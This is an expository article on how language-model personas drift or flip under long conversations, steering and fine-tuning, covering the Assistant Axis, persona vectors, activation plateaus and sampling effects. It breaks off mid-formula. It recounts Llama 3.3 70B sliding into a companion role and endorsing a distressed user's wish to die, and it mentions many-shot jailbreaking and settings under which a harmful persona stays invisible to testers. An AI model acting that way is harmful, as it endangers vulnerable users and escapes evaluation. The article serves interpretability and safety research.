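# Continuous activation drift and discrete behavioral flips in language models

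## Projections, personas and behavioral flips

A large language model can write in the voice of many characters. Researchers call a character a persona when its traits and style stay consistent across the model's responses. Developers train chat models to answer by default as one persona, the helpful AI assistant. That persona can change during a long conversation, after further training, or when a researcher alters the numbers inside the model while it runs. Some of these changes are drift, which passes through intermediate values. Others are flips, which are large changes over a small range of the quantity being varied. The same change often looks like drift on one measure and a flip on another.

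Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe a conversation of this sort with Meta's chat model Llama 3.3 70B. A simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to the model. Llama's early replies were cautious and described its goal as providing assistance. Later it wrote, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, describes Llama as gradually taking on the role of a romantic companion. The user then wrote that they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else, and finally that they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama's reply endorsed the idea and did not treat the message as an emergency.

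For each turn of that conversation, Lu and colleagues computed a single number measuring how Assistant-like the model's internal state was, and this number fell gradually. A reviewer who checked only whether each reply encouraged suicide would have found a flip, because the answer has to change from no to yes at some particular reply. Someone reading for tone would have seen a gradual change, with a stretch of growing intimacy between the caution and the endorsement.

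### Activations, directions and projections

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers (80 of them in Llama 3.3 70B). Each layer takes in information from earlier tokens, processes it further, and adds the result to the vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe this process in more detail in *Where is the Mind?*.

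An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Moving in a given direction in that space changes the numbers in fixed proportions. Much of the research on how language models work internally relies on the finding that many recognizable concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions.

The projection of an activation is a single number for how far it lies along a chosen direction. Geometrically, one drops a perpendicular from the point to the line. Arithmetically, one takes the dot product of the activation h with a vector v that points in the chosen direction and has length one:

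p = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

For a two-dimensional example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The activation (3, 1) has the projection 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The activation (−1, 4) has the same projection, since −0.6 + 3.2 = 2.6. The two points are far apart, but their projections are equal because a projection onto v leaves out everything at right angles to v. With thousands of dimensions, it leaves out much more.

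The usual way to find a direction for a persona is a difference of means. One collects activations from text that shows the persona and from comparable text that does not, averages each set, and subtracts:

d = mean activation with the persona − mean activation without it

Features that the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, tend to cancel, but any consistent difference remains, even an accidental one, so the choice of comparison text matters. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes this method for traits such as evil and sycophancy, with prompts that elicit opposite behaviors. To continue the example, suppose Assistant responses average (5, 2) and role-playing responses average (2, −2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), the v above. The Assistant average then projects to 4.6 and the role-playing average to −0.4.

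A direction found this way might merely accompany the persona without doing anything to produce it. Steering is the standard check. A researcher adds a multiple m of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and looks for a change in behavior. At the layer where the addition happens, the effect on the projection is exact, because v has length one:

(h + m·v) · v = h · v + m

Steering (3, 1) with m = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6), whose projection is 4.6. This projection matches the Assistant average, although the activation itself still differs from the average Assistant activation. The effect of the altered activation on later layers has to be determined by experiment. In Anthropic's experiments, adding the "evil" vector led a model to write about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector led it to flatter the user.

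### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the default persona. They used another language model to help draw up 275 roles, among them editor, jester, oracle and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation, and was asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. One question was "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", which a diplomat and a trickster should answer differently. For the default Assistant, they collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions, using either neutral instructions such as "Respond as yourself" or no system prompt. They repeated this on three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

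A language model judge sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play (the response still identifies its author as an AI) and no role-play. Lu and colleagues dropped the responses with no role-play, kept the full and partial groups separate, and required at least ten responses in a group. They averaged the activations over all the response tokens in each group to get one role vector. The Assistant Axis is the mean default Assistant activation minus the mean of the fully role-playing vectors. They computed it at every layer and mostly used the middle one. A high projection on this axis means that the model's state resembles its default, and a low one means that it resembles the average of many varied roles.

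There is decent evidence that the axis captures something real. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, produced a similar leading direction from the role vectors alone. The cosine similarity between the two directions was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model, on a scale where 1 means they are the same. Steering along the axis also changed how a model described itself. When prompted to act as a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it said it was "C-17", a coder who prays to the god of the code.

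The axis is only one direction in a large space. On ordinary chat responses, the components of the whole persona space that Lu and colleagues mapped accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the response's subject and sentence structure. Lu and colleagues also write that assuming a single linear direction for the Assistant is "likely flawed".

### Four levels of measurement

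The readout is everything between an activation and a judgment about the model's behavior: the later layers, the token probabilities, the sampling and the scoring. A researcher can measure at several points along the way.

The projection is the innermost level. It can take any value, and each token has its own. Beckmann and Butlin point out that it fluctuates from token to token within a response. Lu and colleagues' curves for single conversations average it over all the response tokens in a turn, so each point on a smooth-looking curve is the mean of many scattered values.

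Token probabilities are a measure closer to the model's output. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they would make a given statement, using statements that fit or contradict a persona such as a psychopath. They read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens "Yes" and "No", which gives a number between 0 and 1 without sampling any text. This method depends on the answer being one token long, and there is no equally simple way to compute the probability that a reply of several paragraphs is in character.

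Sampled text is what a user sees. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6, a single answer still contains either "Yes" or "No".

The judged label comes last. In the steering experiment on roles, Lu and colleagues had a judge model label each response as coming from the Assistant, a human character, a nonhuman character or a mystical character, or as ambiguous, incoherent or other. They instructed the judge to label any response that gives a human name as a human character, so two words can determine the label of a long answer. Researchers usually report the fraction of responses with a given label, which can be 0.5 even though each response has just one label.

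### What the researcher varies

A claim that a change is gradual or sudden must also specify the variable the change is measured against. Steering strength is the cleanest choice because the experimenter can set it to any value while holding everything else fixed.

Tracking drift across conversation turns is much messier, because every turn brings a new user message. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest message predicted the next response's position on the Assistant Axis fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but predicted the change from the previous response poorly (R² of 0.10). A jump between two turns may therefore reflect an abrupt change in what the user wrote.

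Other studies vary the amount of harmful training data. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning (further training) on narrowly harmful examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the rate of misaligned answers from the model Qwen2.5-14B spiked as soon as training on risky data began, and it fell back within 40 examples of corrective data. That recovery would look abrupt if measured every 40 examples, but might look gradual if measured after each one. Training step is a related but separate measure, because it counts updates within a single training run, which can pass over the same examples several times. Anthropic proposes tracking persona vectors across training steps to catch changes in a model's character during training.

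In the strict mathematical sense, whether a change is continuous or discrete reveals very little about personas, because the answer follows from how the models and conversations are structured. For a fixed text, the operations in a dense transformer (the architecture of all three models that Lu and colleagues studied) are continuous, so the projection and the next-token probabilities are always continuous functions of steering strength. Sampled text is always discrete because it consists of tokens. Conversation turns are also discrete, so nothing can vary continuously from one turn to the next.

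A large change in behavior over a small range can be a discovery, but stating it requires both a level of the behavior and the quantity being varied. "The model flips" needs these details before anyone can check it, as in "the probability of Yes goes from 0.1 to 0.9 as steering strength goes from 1.0 to 1.2."

### Smooth and abrupt, inside and outside

Once the level and the quantity are fixed, a model's internals and its behavior can each change smoothly or abruptly, and there is at least a rough example of each of the four combinations.

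| | Smooth or little-changed behavior | Abrupt behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth internals** | Under weak steering, each equal increase in strength changes the probability of a persona-matching answer by about the same amount (Bigelow and colleagues). | Near a tipping point, slightly more steering or a few more examples in the prompt shifts the answers from mostly out of character to mostly in character (Bigelow and colleagues). |
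| **Abrupt internals** | A prompt to play an angel puts the projection about as far from the Assistant as a prompt to play a demon, but leads to fewer harmful answers (Lu and colleagues). | An opening message tells Qwen to play a broker of insider information. The projection starts far from the Assistant, and the answers to unethical requests are harmful from early on (Lu and colleagues). |

Both cells in the top row come from the same experiments. Bigelow and colleagues found an S-shaped relation between steering strength and the probability of a persona-matching answer. The curve was nearly straight for strengths between −1 and 1 and flattened outside that range. Someone who looks only at the straight part will report a smooth response, while someone who plots the whole range, or takes large steps along it, may well report a jump. The S shape comes from the logistic form of the readout.

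The angel is the weakest of the four examples. Lu and colleagues scored harmful answers, on which an angel differs from a demon. If they had scored style instead, both characters would presumably have counted as an abrupt change from the Assistant's usual prose. The example also compares separate prompts rather than a gradual change from one to the other. Still, it shows that the projection can move a lot without an equally large change in the behavior of interest. Across all 275 roles, the correlation between the projection after a role prompt and the rate of harmful answers on the next turn was only moderate, with a magnitude between 0.39 and 0.52.

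One model's place in the table also does not reliably predict another's. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, broke activations down into many narrower directions and found a group of them that separates the detached Assistant from immersed role-play and storytelling. They call the immersed state Immersive Simulation Mode. When users expressed strong emotion, this state sometimes appeared without any request for role-play, and the replies became theatrical. It appeared immediately in Gemma-3-4B, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns. Both models are small, and they differ in many ways besides their personas, so the reason for the contrast is unclear.

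## How a small shift in a projection can flip an answer

The S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues found appears whenever a score that changes at a steady rate is converted into a probability, so a model needs no internal switch to produce it. An answer can also change abruptly because the layers after the altered activation absorb small changes, then respond strongly once the activation crosses a boundary. The two mechanisms can look alike on a plot of probability, but they differ in how much an observer can learn about the jump before it happens.

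### The logistic readout

A language model ends its computation by giving every possible next token a score, called a logit. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If "Yes" and "No" are the only answers that matter, dividing one probability by the other cancels that sum:

p / (1 − p) = e^(Yes logit) / e^(No logit) = e^(Yes logit − No logit)

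From here on, p is a probability rather than a projection. The ratio on the left is the odds of "Yes", and its logarithm, the log-odds, equals the difference between the two logits.

Each logit is the dot product of the model's final vector with a fixed vector for that token. Adding m·v to the final vector therefore changes the difference between the logits by m times a constant, if one ignores the rescaling that models apply just before this step. The result is a straight line:

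log(p / (1 − p)) = a·m + b

The intercept b is the log-odds without steering, and the slope a is the amount that each unit of steering adds. Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·m + b))) = σ(a·m + b)

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. Researchers usually steer in the middle of a model, with many layers still to come. The architecture does not guarantee a straight line in that case, so whether the log-odds follow one is a matter for experiment.

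Suppose they do, with a = 2 and b = −6, and let p be the probability of an answer that fits some persona.

| Steering strength m | Log-odds | Odds | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 1 to 403 | 0.2% |
| 1 | −4 | 1 to 55 | 2% |
| 2 | −2 | 1 to 7.4 | 12% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 5 | 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

Each row adds 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The first step raises the probability by less than two percentage points, while the step from 2 to 3 raises it by 38. Both steps add the same amount of steering, but the later one has a larger effect because the two answers were already close to even.

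When the log-odds of an answer follow a straight line am + b in the steering strength m, the slope a determines how much steering it takes to raise the answer's probability from 10% to 90%. Those probabilities correspond to log-odds of −2.2 (the natural logarithm of 1/9) and +2.2, so the line has to rise by 4.4, which takes 4.4/a units of steering. With a = 2 and b = −6, that is 2.2 units, from m = 1.9 to m = 4.1. The intercept b sets the midpoint of the transition, at m = −b/a, but doesn't affect its width. For the probability to rise from 10% to 90% between steering strengths of 1.0 and 1.2, the slope would have to be about 22.

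If the steering vector has length one and nothing else about the activation changes, the horizontal axis can also be read as a projection. A gradual increase of 2 in the projection may barely change the answers, but a further increase of 2 then reverses most of them.

### Steering and examples on one scale

Bigelow and colleagues tested the straight line by combining steering with a second way of changing a persona, putting examples in the prompt. Models can pick up patterns from examples without further training, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt contains dozens of exchanges in which the assistant answers like a psychopath, the model tends to answer the next question the same way.

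The experiment used five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The answer that fits the persona is "Yes" for half the questions in each set and "No" for the other half, so a steering vector that only made "Yes" more likely would raise the score on one half and lower it equally on the other.

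The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B prompts containing 0 to 128 example exchanges, all consistent with the persona. They then steered each model at 33 strengths by adding a difference-of-means vector at the single layer where steering worked best.

Their model of the results treats the persona as a hypothesis that gains or loses support. The log-odds of a persona-matching answer are

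log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples. The intercept b stands for how likely the persona is before any examples or steering, and steering adds to it. The last term is the evidence from the examples. If each example counted equally, N of them would add an amount proportional to N. Earlier studies found diminishing returns instead, in the form of a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply N by a discount of N^(−α). With α = 0.5, four times as many examples provide only twice the evidence. The constant γ sets the size of the whole term. The probability is again σ of the log-odds. (One intermediate equation in the paper prints a minus sign in front of the log-odds, which would make the persona less likely as its support grows. The final formula and the measured curves go the other way.)

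Because the two influences add up, steering changes how many examples it takes to make the persona the likelier answer. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The worked example continues with a = 2 and b = −6, and adds γ = 1 and α = 0.5 for easy arithmetic. Without steering, the crossover comes at 36 examples. With m = 1 it comes at 16, with m = 2 at 4, and with m = 3 no examples are needed. A prompt with 16 examples then yields the persona 12% of the time at m = 0, 50% at m = 1 and 88% at m = 2. The same steering would look harmless in an empty prompt, where moving from m = 0 to m = 1 raises the probability from 0.2% to 2%. This matters in practice because attackers already use long lists of examples to get past a model's safety training, a technique called many-shot jailbreaking.

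The formula fits well. Bigelow and colleagues estimated its four constants separately for each model and question set, leaving out about three neighboring steering strengths at a time and predicting the results at those strengths from the rest. For Llama, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five sets. However, Llama's probabilities were near 1 over long stretches of the data, so any curve that started low and ended high would have correlated fairly well with them. Predicting the crossover is a stricter test because the formula has to put the jump in the right place. The correlation between predicted and measured crossovers was 0.97 for both Llama and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen.

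The fit also holds beyond the main experiment. For the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples, the correlation with held-out probabilities was again 0.98. It was 0.96 when the model learned from examples to swap the labels in a sentiment task, and 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to express. All of these fits use averages over many sampled prompts, so they do not show that each prompt follows the same curve.

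### Where the straight line ends

The formula holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, this range was roughly −3 to 3 on the three "dark" personality traits and −1.5 to 1.5 on the two nihilist sets. At larger strengths, up to 10 in both directions, the probability of a persona-matching answer stopped rising and drifted back toward 50%, even in prompts with many examples. Steering had no clear effect on a fourth model, phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the personas nonlinearly or hardly at all, or that their method found a poor vector.

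The score could return to 50% without the model returning to the Assistant. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau proved that under extreme steering a transformer's output no longer depends on the prompt. Transformers rescale their vectors before using them, so once m·v is far larger than everything else, only the direction of v is left. A model in that state would give the same mix of "Yes" and "No" to every question. Since "Yes" fits the persona on exactly half the questions, the model would score 50% regardless of the mix. Other kinds of breakdown could also produce this score.

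The same researchers also studied how probabilities change as steering increases, using a simplified model in which each concept is a set of tokens. They proved that the target concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve. The probability of most individual tokens instead rises, peaks and then falls. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose "the" has a logit of 4 that steering does not affect, "happy" starts at 0 and gains 2 per unit of steering, and "ecstatic" starts at −3 and gains 3 per unit.

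| m | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 13% |
| 2 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 58% |
| 3 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 27% | 73% | 99.5% |

As steering toward joy gets stronger, "happy" becomes more likely until "ecstatic" overtakes it, and then less likely, while the combined probability of the two words keeps rising. A researcher who tracked only "happy" would conclude that strong steering works against joy. How the response appears to change with steering strength can therefore depend on which words the researcher counts.

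Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven language models. They steered toward 12 concepts, such as evil, joy and depression, sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and used a judge model to check whether the concept was present. The share of completions showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as the strength changed. In the exceptions, some strengths made a punctuation mark the most likely next token, and the text degenerated before the concept could fully appear. Their theory also implies that steering in any direction makes a well-trained model worse at predicting ordinary text. Near zero, this damage grows with the square of the strength, so doubling a small amount of steering roughly quadruples the damage.

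Another way to describe the limit is to keep the logistic formula and let its effect fade. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from the idea that normal text produces activations in only a small part of the available space, and that the later layers handle activations outside it badly. Their formula multiplies the steered part of the log-odds by a factor D, which is close to 1 for weak steering and falls toward 0 as steering pushes the activation away from familiar territory:

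log-odds = (a·m + β)·D(m) + b

With a = 2, β = −6 and b = 0, this matches the earlier example as long as D stays at 1, so m = 4 gives 88%. If D has fallen to 0.02 by m = 10, the log-odds are 14 × 0.02 = 0.28, and the probability drops to 57%.

Xu and colleagues fitted this formula to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on psychopathy, power-seeking and a set of general concepts. In most settings it accounted for more than 95% of the variation. The raw measurements are more informative than this fit, because the formula has nine adjustable constants and could follow many smooth curves. The log-odds changed in a nearly straight line around m = 0, then bent, then leveled off. The same three stages appeared when the researchers scaled up a small change to the model's weights instead of a steering vector.

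*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that some concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector produces the opposite of the intended behavior. These concepts have a negative slope a in the logistic formula, which is another reason to measure the slope for each persona and model instead of assuming it.

### Flat regions with sharp boundaries

In the logistic account, any amount of steering changes the log-odds, but experiments that alter activations in early layers have found long stretches over which the output barely changes.

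An early systematic study came from Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took pairs of prompts and recorded the activation of the last token after the first layer, calling it A for one prompt and B for the other. They then ran the first prompt again with A replaced by a point between the two:

A + t·(B − A), with t going from 0 to 1 in 50 steps

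For each t, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the vector after the last layer had moved from its original value. They divided this distance by the full distance between the two ends to put every curve on a scale from 0 to 1.

One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". The most likely next token is "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, the curves for such dissimilar pairs were flat, then jumped, then were flat again. The difference between the logits of the two most likely tokens followed a similar pattern, so the jump also appeared in the model's predictions. Pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues concluded that activation space divides into stable regions within which the output hardly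 changes, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions.

Because the researchers scaled every curve to end at 1, the straight lines for similar prompts may represent steady but very small changes. A straight line is consistent with both prompts lying in one region, as Janiak and colleagues propose, but its shape alone is not enough to establish that.

They also ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, taken from English books, through models of different sizes. The jump was steeper in larger models. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, and the jump sharpened as the models were trained on more text. For OLMo-7B, they mapped a two-dimensional slice through the space of activations, colored by the model's output. The untrained model's map was a smooth blend of colors, which broke up later in training into solid patches with narrow borders.

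In larger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar pairs differed less, perhaps because a more capable model treats "mist" and "dust" as more distinct. When the researchers altered activations after the seventh layer instead of the first, the curves became smoother, though a clear jump remained. They saw comparable results in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, but not in Gemma.

### How the layers build a plateau

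Later work calls the flat stretches activation plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, traced them through GPT-2 Large, an older model with 36 layers. They repeated the interpolation but recorded the result after every layer. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the jump a little steeper.

A simple calculation shows how many mild effects can add up to a sharp one. Describe a point between the two prompts by a number x, with 0 for the first prompt and 1 for the second. Suppose each layer changes x to 3x² − 2x³. This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are, and pulls everything else gently toward the nearer end. A point that starts at 0.40 then moves as follows over five layers:

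0.40 → 0.35 → 0.28 → 0.20 → 0.10 → 0.03

By symmetry, a point that starts at 0.60 ends at 0.97, just as one that starts at 0.40 ends at 0.03. The gap between them has grown from 0.20 to 0.94, although no single layer made a large change. Points that started near either end are now almost exactly at that end.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also looked for the part of the layer that produces the plateaus. A transformer layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token's vector separately. The plateaus mostly remained when they held the attention blocks' output constant across the interpolation, but disappeared when they did the same to the MLP blocks. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model retrained to work without its usual rescaling step. The sensitivity of each MLP's output to small changes in its input spiked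 at the boundary. These results come from one old model, but they make it unlikely that the jump is a side effect of rescaling.

One proposal is that training produces plateaus because they help correct errors. Many researchers think that models represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, which requires the features' directions to overlap slightly. Each active feature then adds a faint signal to others. A model would therefore do better to suppress faint signals and pass on strong ones, and this kind of threshold would create plateaus.

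Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested one consequence of this idea. If layers preserve real features and suppress everything else, a push along one feature's direction should break out of the plateau sooner than an equal push along a mixture of two. They rotated activations at the second layer toward a chosen direction without changing their length, and recorded the "plateau-breaking angle" at which the later response passed half of its maximum. The directions came from contrasts such as male and female, wealth and poverty, or one language and another.

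The results from six models agreed with the prediction. The researchers summarize them with an exponent that equals 2 if mixtures break the plateau as easily as pure directions, and is higher if mixtures break it less easily. The exponent was about 2.3 for the contrast directions and about 2 for random ones. The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive features, an exponent of 2.3 in their formula implies that an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than either feature alone. The researchers argue, from a toy model whose true features they knew, that the real effect could be larger than measured because the directions are imperfect.

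There are other proposed explanations for the plateaus. Models may have learned to be robust to small disturbances, or later layers may pull unfamiliar activations back toward the region that normal text produces. The existence of plateaus is much better established than their cause.

Gemma-2-9B, one of the six models, had clear plateaus. This result is relevant to the 2024 exception but doesn't resolve it, because the earlier paper doesn't name the Gemma model it refers to and the two experiments changed activations differently. Janiak and colleagues moved between the activations of two real prompts, while the newer experiment rotated one activation toward a feature direction.

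### What can be learned before the jump

Suppose an observer can read token probabilities and has tried steering strengths of 0, 1 and 2. The table compares the logistic example with an invented plateau. Both cross 50% at m = 3.

| m | Logistic: log-odds | Logistic: p | Plateau: log-odds | Plateau: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| 1 | −4.0 | 1.8% | −3.9 | 2.0% |
| 2 | −2.0 | 12% | −3.8 | 2.2% |
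| 3 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 88% | 3.8 | 98% |

In the logistic case, the first three readings lie on a line that reaches zero at m = 3, so the observer can predict the crossover before reaching it. Even the reading at m = 0 is useful, although the persona would show up in only about one answer in 400. In the plateau case, the same method finds a slope of 0.1 and predicts a crossover at m = 40, so one step before the flip the observer would still think there was a wide margin of safety.

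A logistic curve is therefore steep in the middle, but its probabilities indicate the distance to the boundary everywhere. Using this information requires access to small probabilities or many samples. An observer who sees only the most likely answer, as with greedy decoding, sees a flat line and a jump whether the curve is logistic or has plateaus. On a plateau, measuring the probabilities more precisely helps little, because they hardly depend on the distance to the boundary. The projection may still help there, since it keeps changing while the output barely changes, but only if the boundary's location is already known.

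The easiest way to tell a logistic readout from a plateau is to plot log-odds instead of probabilities, because the logistic readout then gives a straight line and the plateau a step. By this test, the best evidence on personas favors the logistic readout. Bigelow and colleagues sampled steering strengths every 0.1 between −1 and 1 and found steady effects throughout that range. Xu and colleagues found that the log-odds changed linearly near m = 0 and leveled off further out. A plateau around the unsteered activation would instead produce little response near m = 0 and a strong one further out.

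Differences in method may explain much of this. The persona experiments steered at middle layers, while the plateau experiments mostly altered activations in the first two layers, and plateaus weaken when fewer layers remain after the change. The persona experiments also used directions chosen for their effect on the answer. The plateau experiments used ordinary text, and the boundaries between plateaus separated different continuations of a sentence rather than different characters. It is still unknown whether there are plateaus between personas, especially in long free-form replies.

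### When a continuous curve counts as a flip

An obvious objection to calling any of this a flip is that logistic curves and the edges of plateaus are continuous. A change that looks abrupt at a large scale becomes a gentle slope when one zooms in far enough.

The objection is correct that how steep the curve looks depends on the axis. Making the steering vector ten times as long shrinks the 10–90% range in the running example from 2.2 units to 0.22 without changing the model. The type of axis also matters. With m = 1 and the constants used above, the probability goes from 10% to 90% between about 3 and 38 examples. That range takes up roughly a quarter of a linear axis that ends at 128 examples, but half of a logarithmic axis that runs from 1 to 128.

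The word "flip" is still meaningful. It describes a large change over a small range, so the width of the range means little until it is compared with something, and the changes that occur in actual use are a natural choice. Suppose the transition is 2.2 units of projection wide. If a typical user message moves the projection by 3 units, the whole transition can fit between one reply and the next, and the user will experience a flip. If a typical message moves it by 0.2, the transition will take about eleven turns and feel like drift. Changing the units would scale both numbers equally, so the comparison would stay the same.

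A second answer depends on whether the response is uneven. Equal steps in m are equal distances between activations, however the plot is drawn. Under a logistic readout, equal steps change the log-odds by the same amount everywhere, including at the midpoint. At the edge of a plateau, steps of the same size suddenly change the log-odds much more. In this sense a plateau has a boundary, while a logistic readout has none, however steep its probability curve looks.

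Psychologists face a similar problem in studying categorical perception, where people hear or see a smoothly varying stimulus as belonging to separate categories. They look for a steep curve of category judgments, but also for a peak at the boundary in people's ability to tell neighboring stimuli apart, larger than the judgments alone would predict. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, applied a related test to the activations of six models reading numbers. Activations for numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100 were further apart than the numbers' sizes would predict, but activations for temperatures on opposite sides of the line between cold and hot were not.

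The inputs in that study vary less smoothly than a steering strength, since "9" and "10" already differ in how they are written. Still, the study shows that a model can have a boundary in its activations without a matching boundary in its answers. Llama, Mistral and Phi had the same kind of gap in their activations as Gemma and Qwen, but only Gemma and Qwen could reliably sort numbers by how many digits they had.

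Hysteresis would be stronger evidence of a flip than either of these tests. If a model switched persona at one steering strength when steering was increased and at another when it was decreased, it would have two possible states at the strengths in between, and no change to the axis could turn that into a single smooth curve.

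## Thresholds added by sampling and scoring

The last two parts of the readout, choosing the tokens and scoring the text, come after the model has computed its token probabilities. Either part can turn a small change in probability into a complete change in the recorded result, even when nothing abrupt happens inside the model.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

Suppose a question has two possible one-word answers, one typical of the Assistant and one typical of a villain, and a little steering raises the probability of the villain's answer from 49% to 51%. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the steering switches every run from the Assistant's answer to the villain's. With sampling, it changes the answer in only about one run in fifty.

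Many systems use settings between the two. Temperature divides every logit by a number T, which turns the log-odds a·m + b into (a·m + b)/T. At T = 0.5 the curve is twice as steep as at T = 1, so the 10–90% range in the running example shrinks from 2.2 units of steering to 1.1. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Another common setting, top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest.

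Together, temperature and top-p can hide a persona completely. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, ran Llama-3.1-8B with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, which they describe as the defaults. If there are only two possible answers and the software applies temperature first, as it usually does, temperature raises an answer's probability from 79% to 90%, and top-p then discards the other answer. A villain's answer with a 20% probability would therefore never appear, however many responses a tester collected. Once its original probability passed 21%, it would suddenly appear in one response in ten.

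Pooling many prompts can produce a gradual curve even under greedy decoding. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) studied requests with a mildly unkind premise, to which Llama 3.3 70B sometimes replies with a clarifying question instead of an answer. He steered the model along a difference-of-means direction for this behavior, using greedy decoding and 50 test prompts. Across seven steering strengths from −12 to 12, the share of replies that were clarifying questions rose from 0% to 4%, 16%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 86%. Each prompt had one response per strength, so its label could change only in a step. The share rose gradually because different prompts changed at different strengths.

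### How early text commits a transcript

A model's output becomes part of the text it continues, so if the first answer happens to be in one persona, the next answer is more likely to be in the same persona.

A model might start with equal weight on two personas, the Assistant and a villain, each of which gives its own typical answer with probability 0.99 and the other's with probability 0.01. If the first answer is typical of the villain, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the villain by 0.99/0.01 = 99, which raises its weight from 0.5 to 0.99. A second villainous answer raises the odds to 9,801 to 1 and the weight to 0.9999. If the first answer is instead typical of the Assistant, it raises the Assistant's weight by the same amount. Although the model starts evenly split, about 90% of ten-answer transcripts would contain only one persona's typical answers, compared with 0.2% if each answer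 were a separate coin toss.

Under greedy decoding, a shift from 49% to 51% changes the model's first answer. Because the model then commits to that answer, the shift also determines most of the conversation.

Real models probably do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. In the experiments on in-context learning, each further example had less effect than the one before, so repeated answers may strengthen a persona more slowly than this calculation implies. The speed also depends on how distinctive the answers are. Commitment looks like a flip when a single sentence is enough to identify the persona, but looks like drift when each answer is only weak evidence. If each persona gives its typical answer only 60% of the time, the villain's typical answers must outnumber the Assistant's by 12 before the villain's weight passes 0.99, which takes about 60 answers on average. At 55%, it takes about 230.

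Li and colleagues proved a more general result about when this happens. They treat a model's possible outputs as a mixture of groups, such as safe and harmful replies. If a harmful reply is cut short and the model finishes it again many times, nearly all the new endings are harmful when the cut is late, but safe endings return in their usual proportion when the cut is early. The stretch of text over which the proportion changes is a "critical window".

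The theorem compares the openings of texts, up to the cut. It measures the difference between two sets of openings by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to any event. Let S be a group of outputs and s a smaller group within it. Suppose that openings from s and S differ by at most ε, while openings from S and from everything outside S differ by at least 1 − ε². Finishing the texts from s again then gives a distribution that differs from S by at most

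ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

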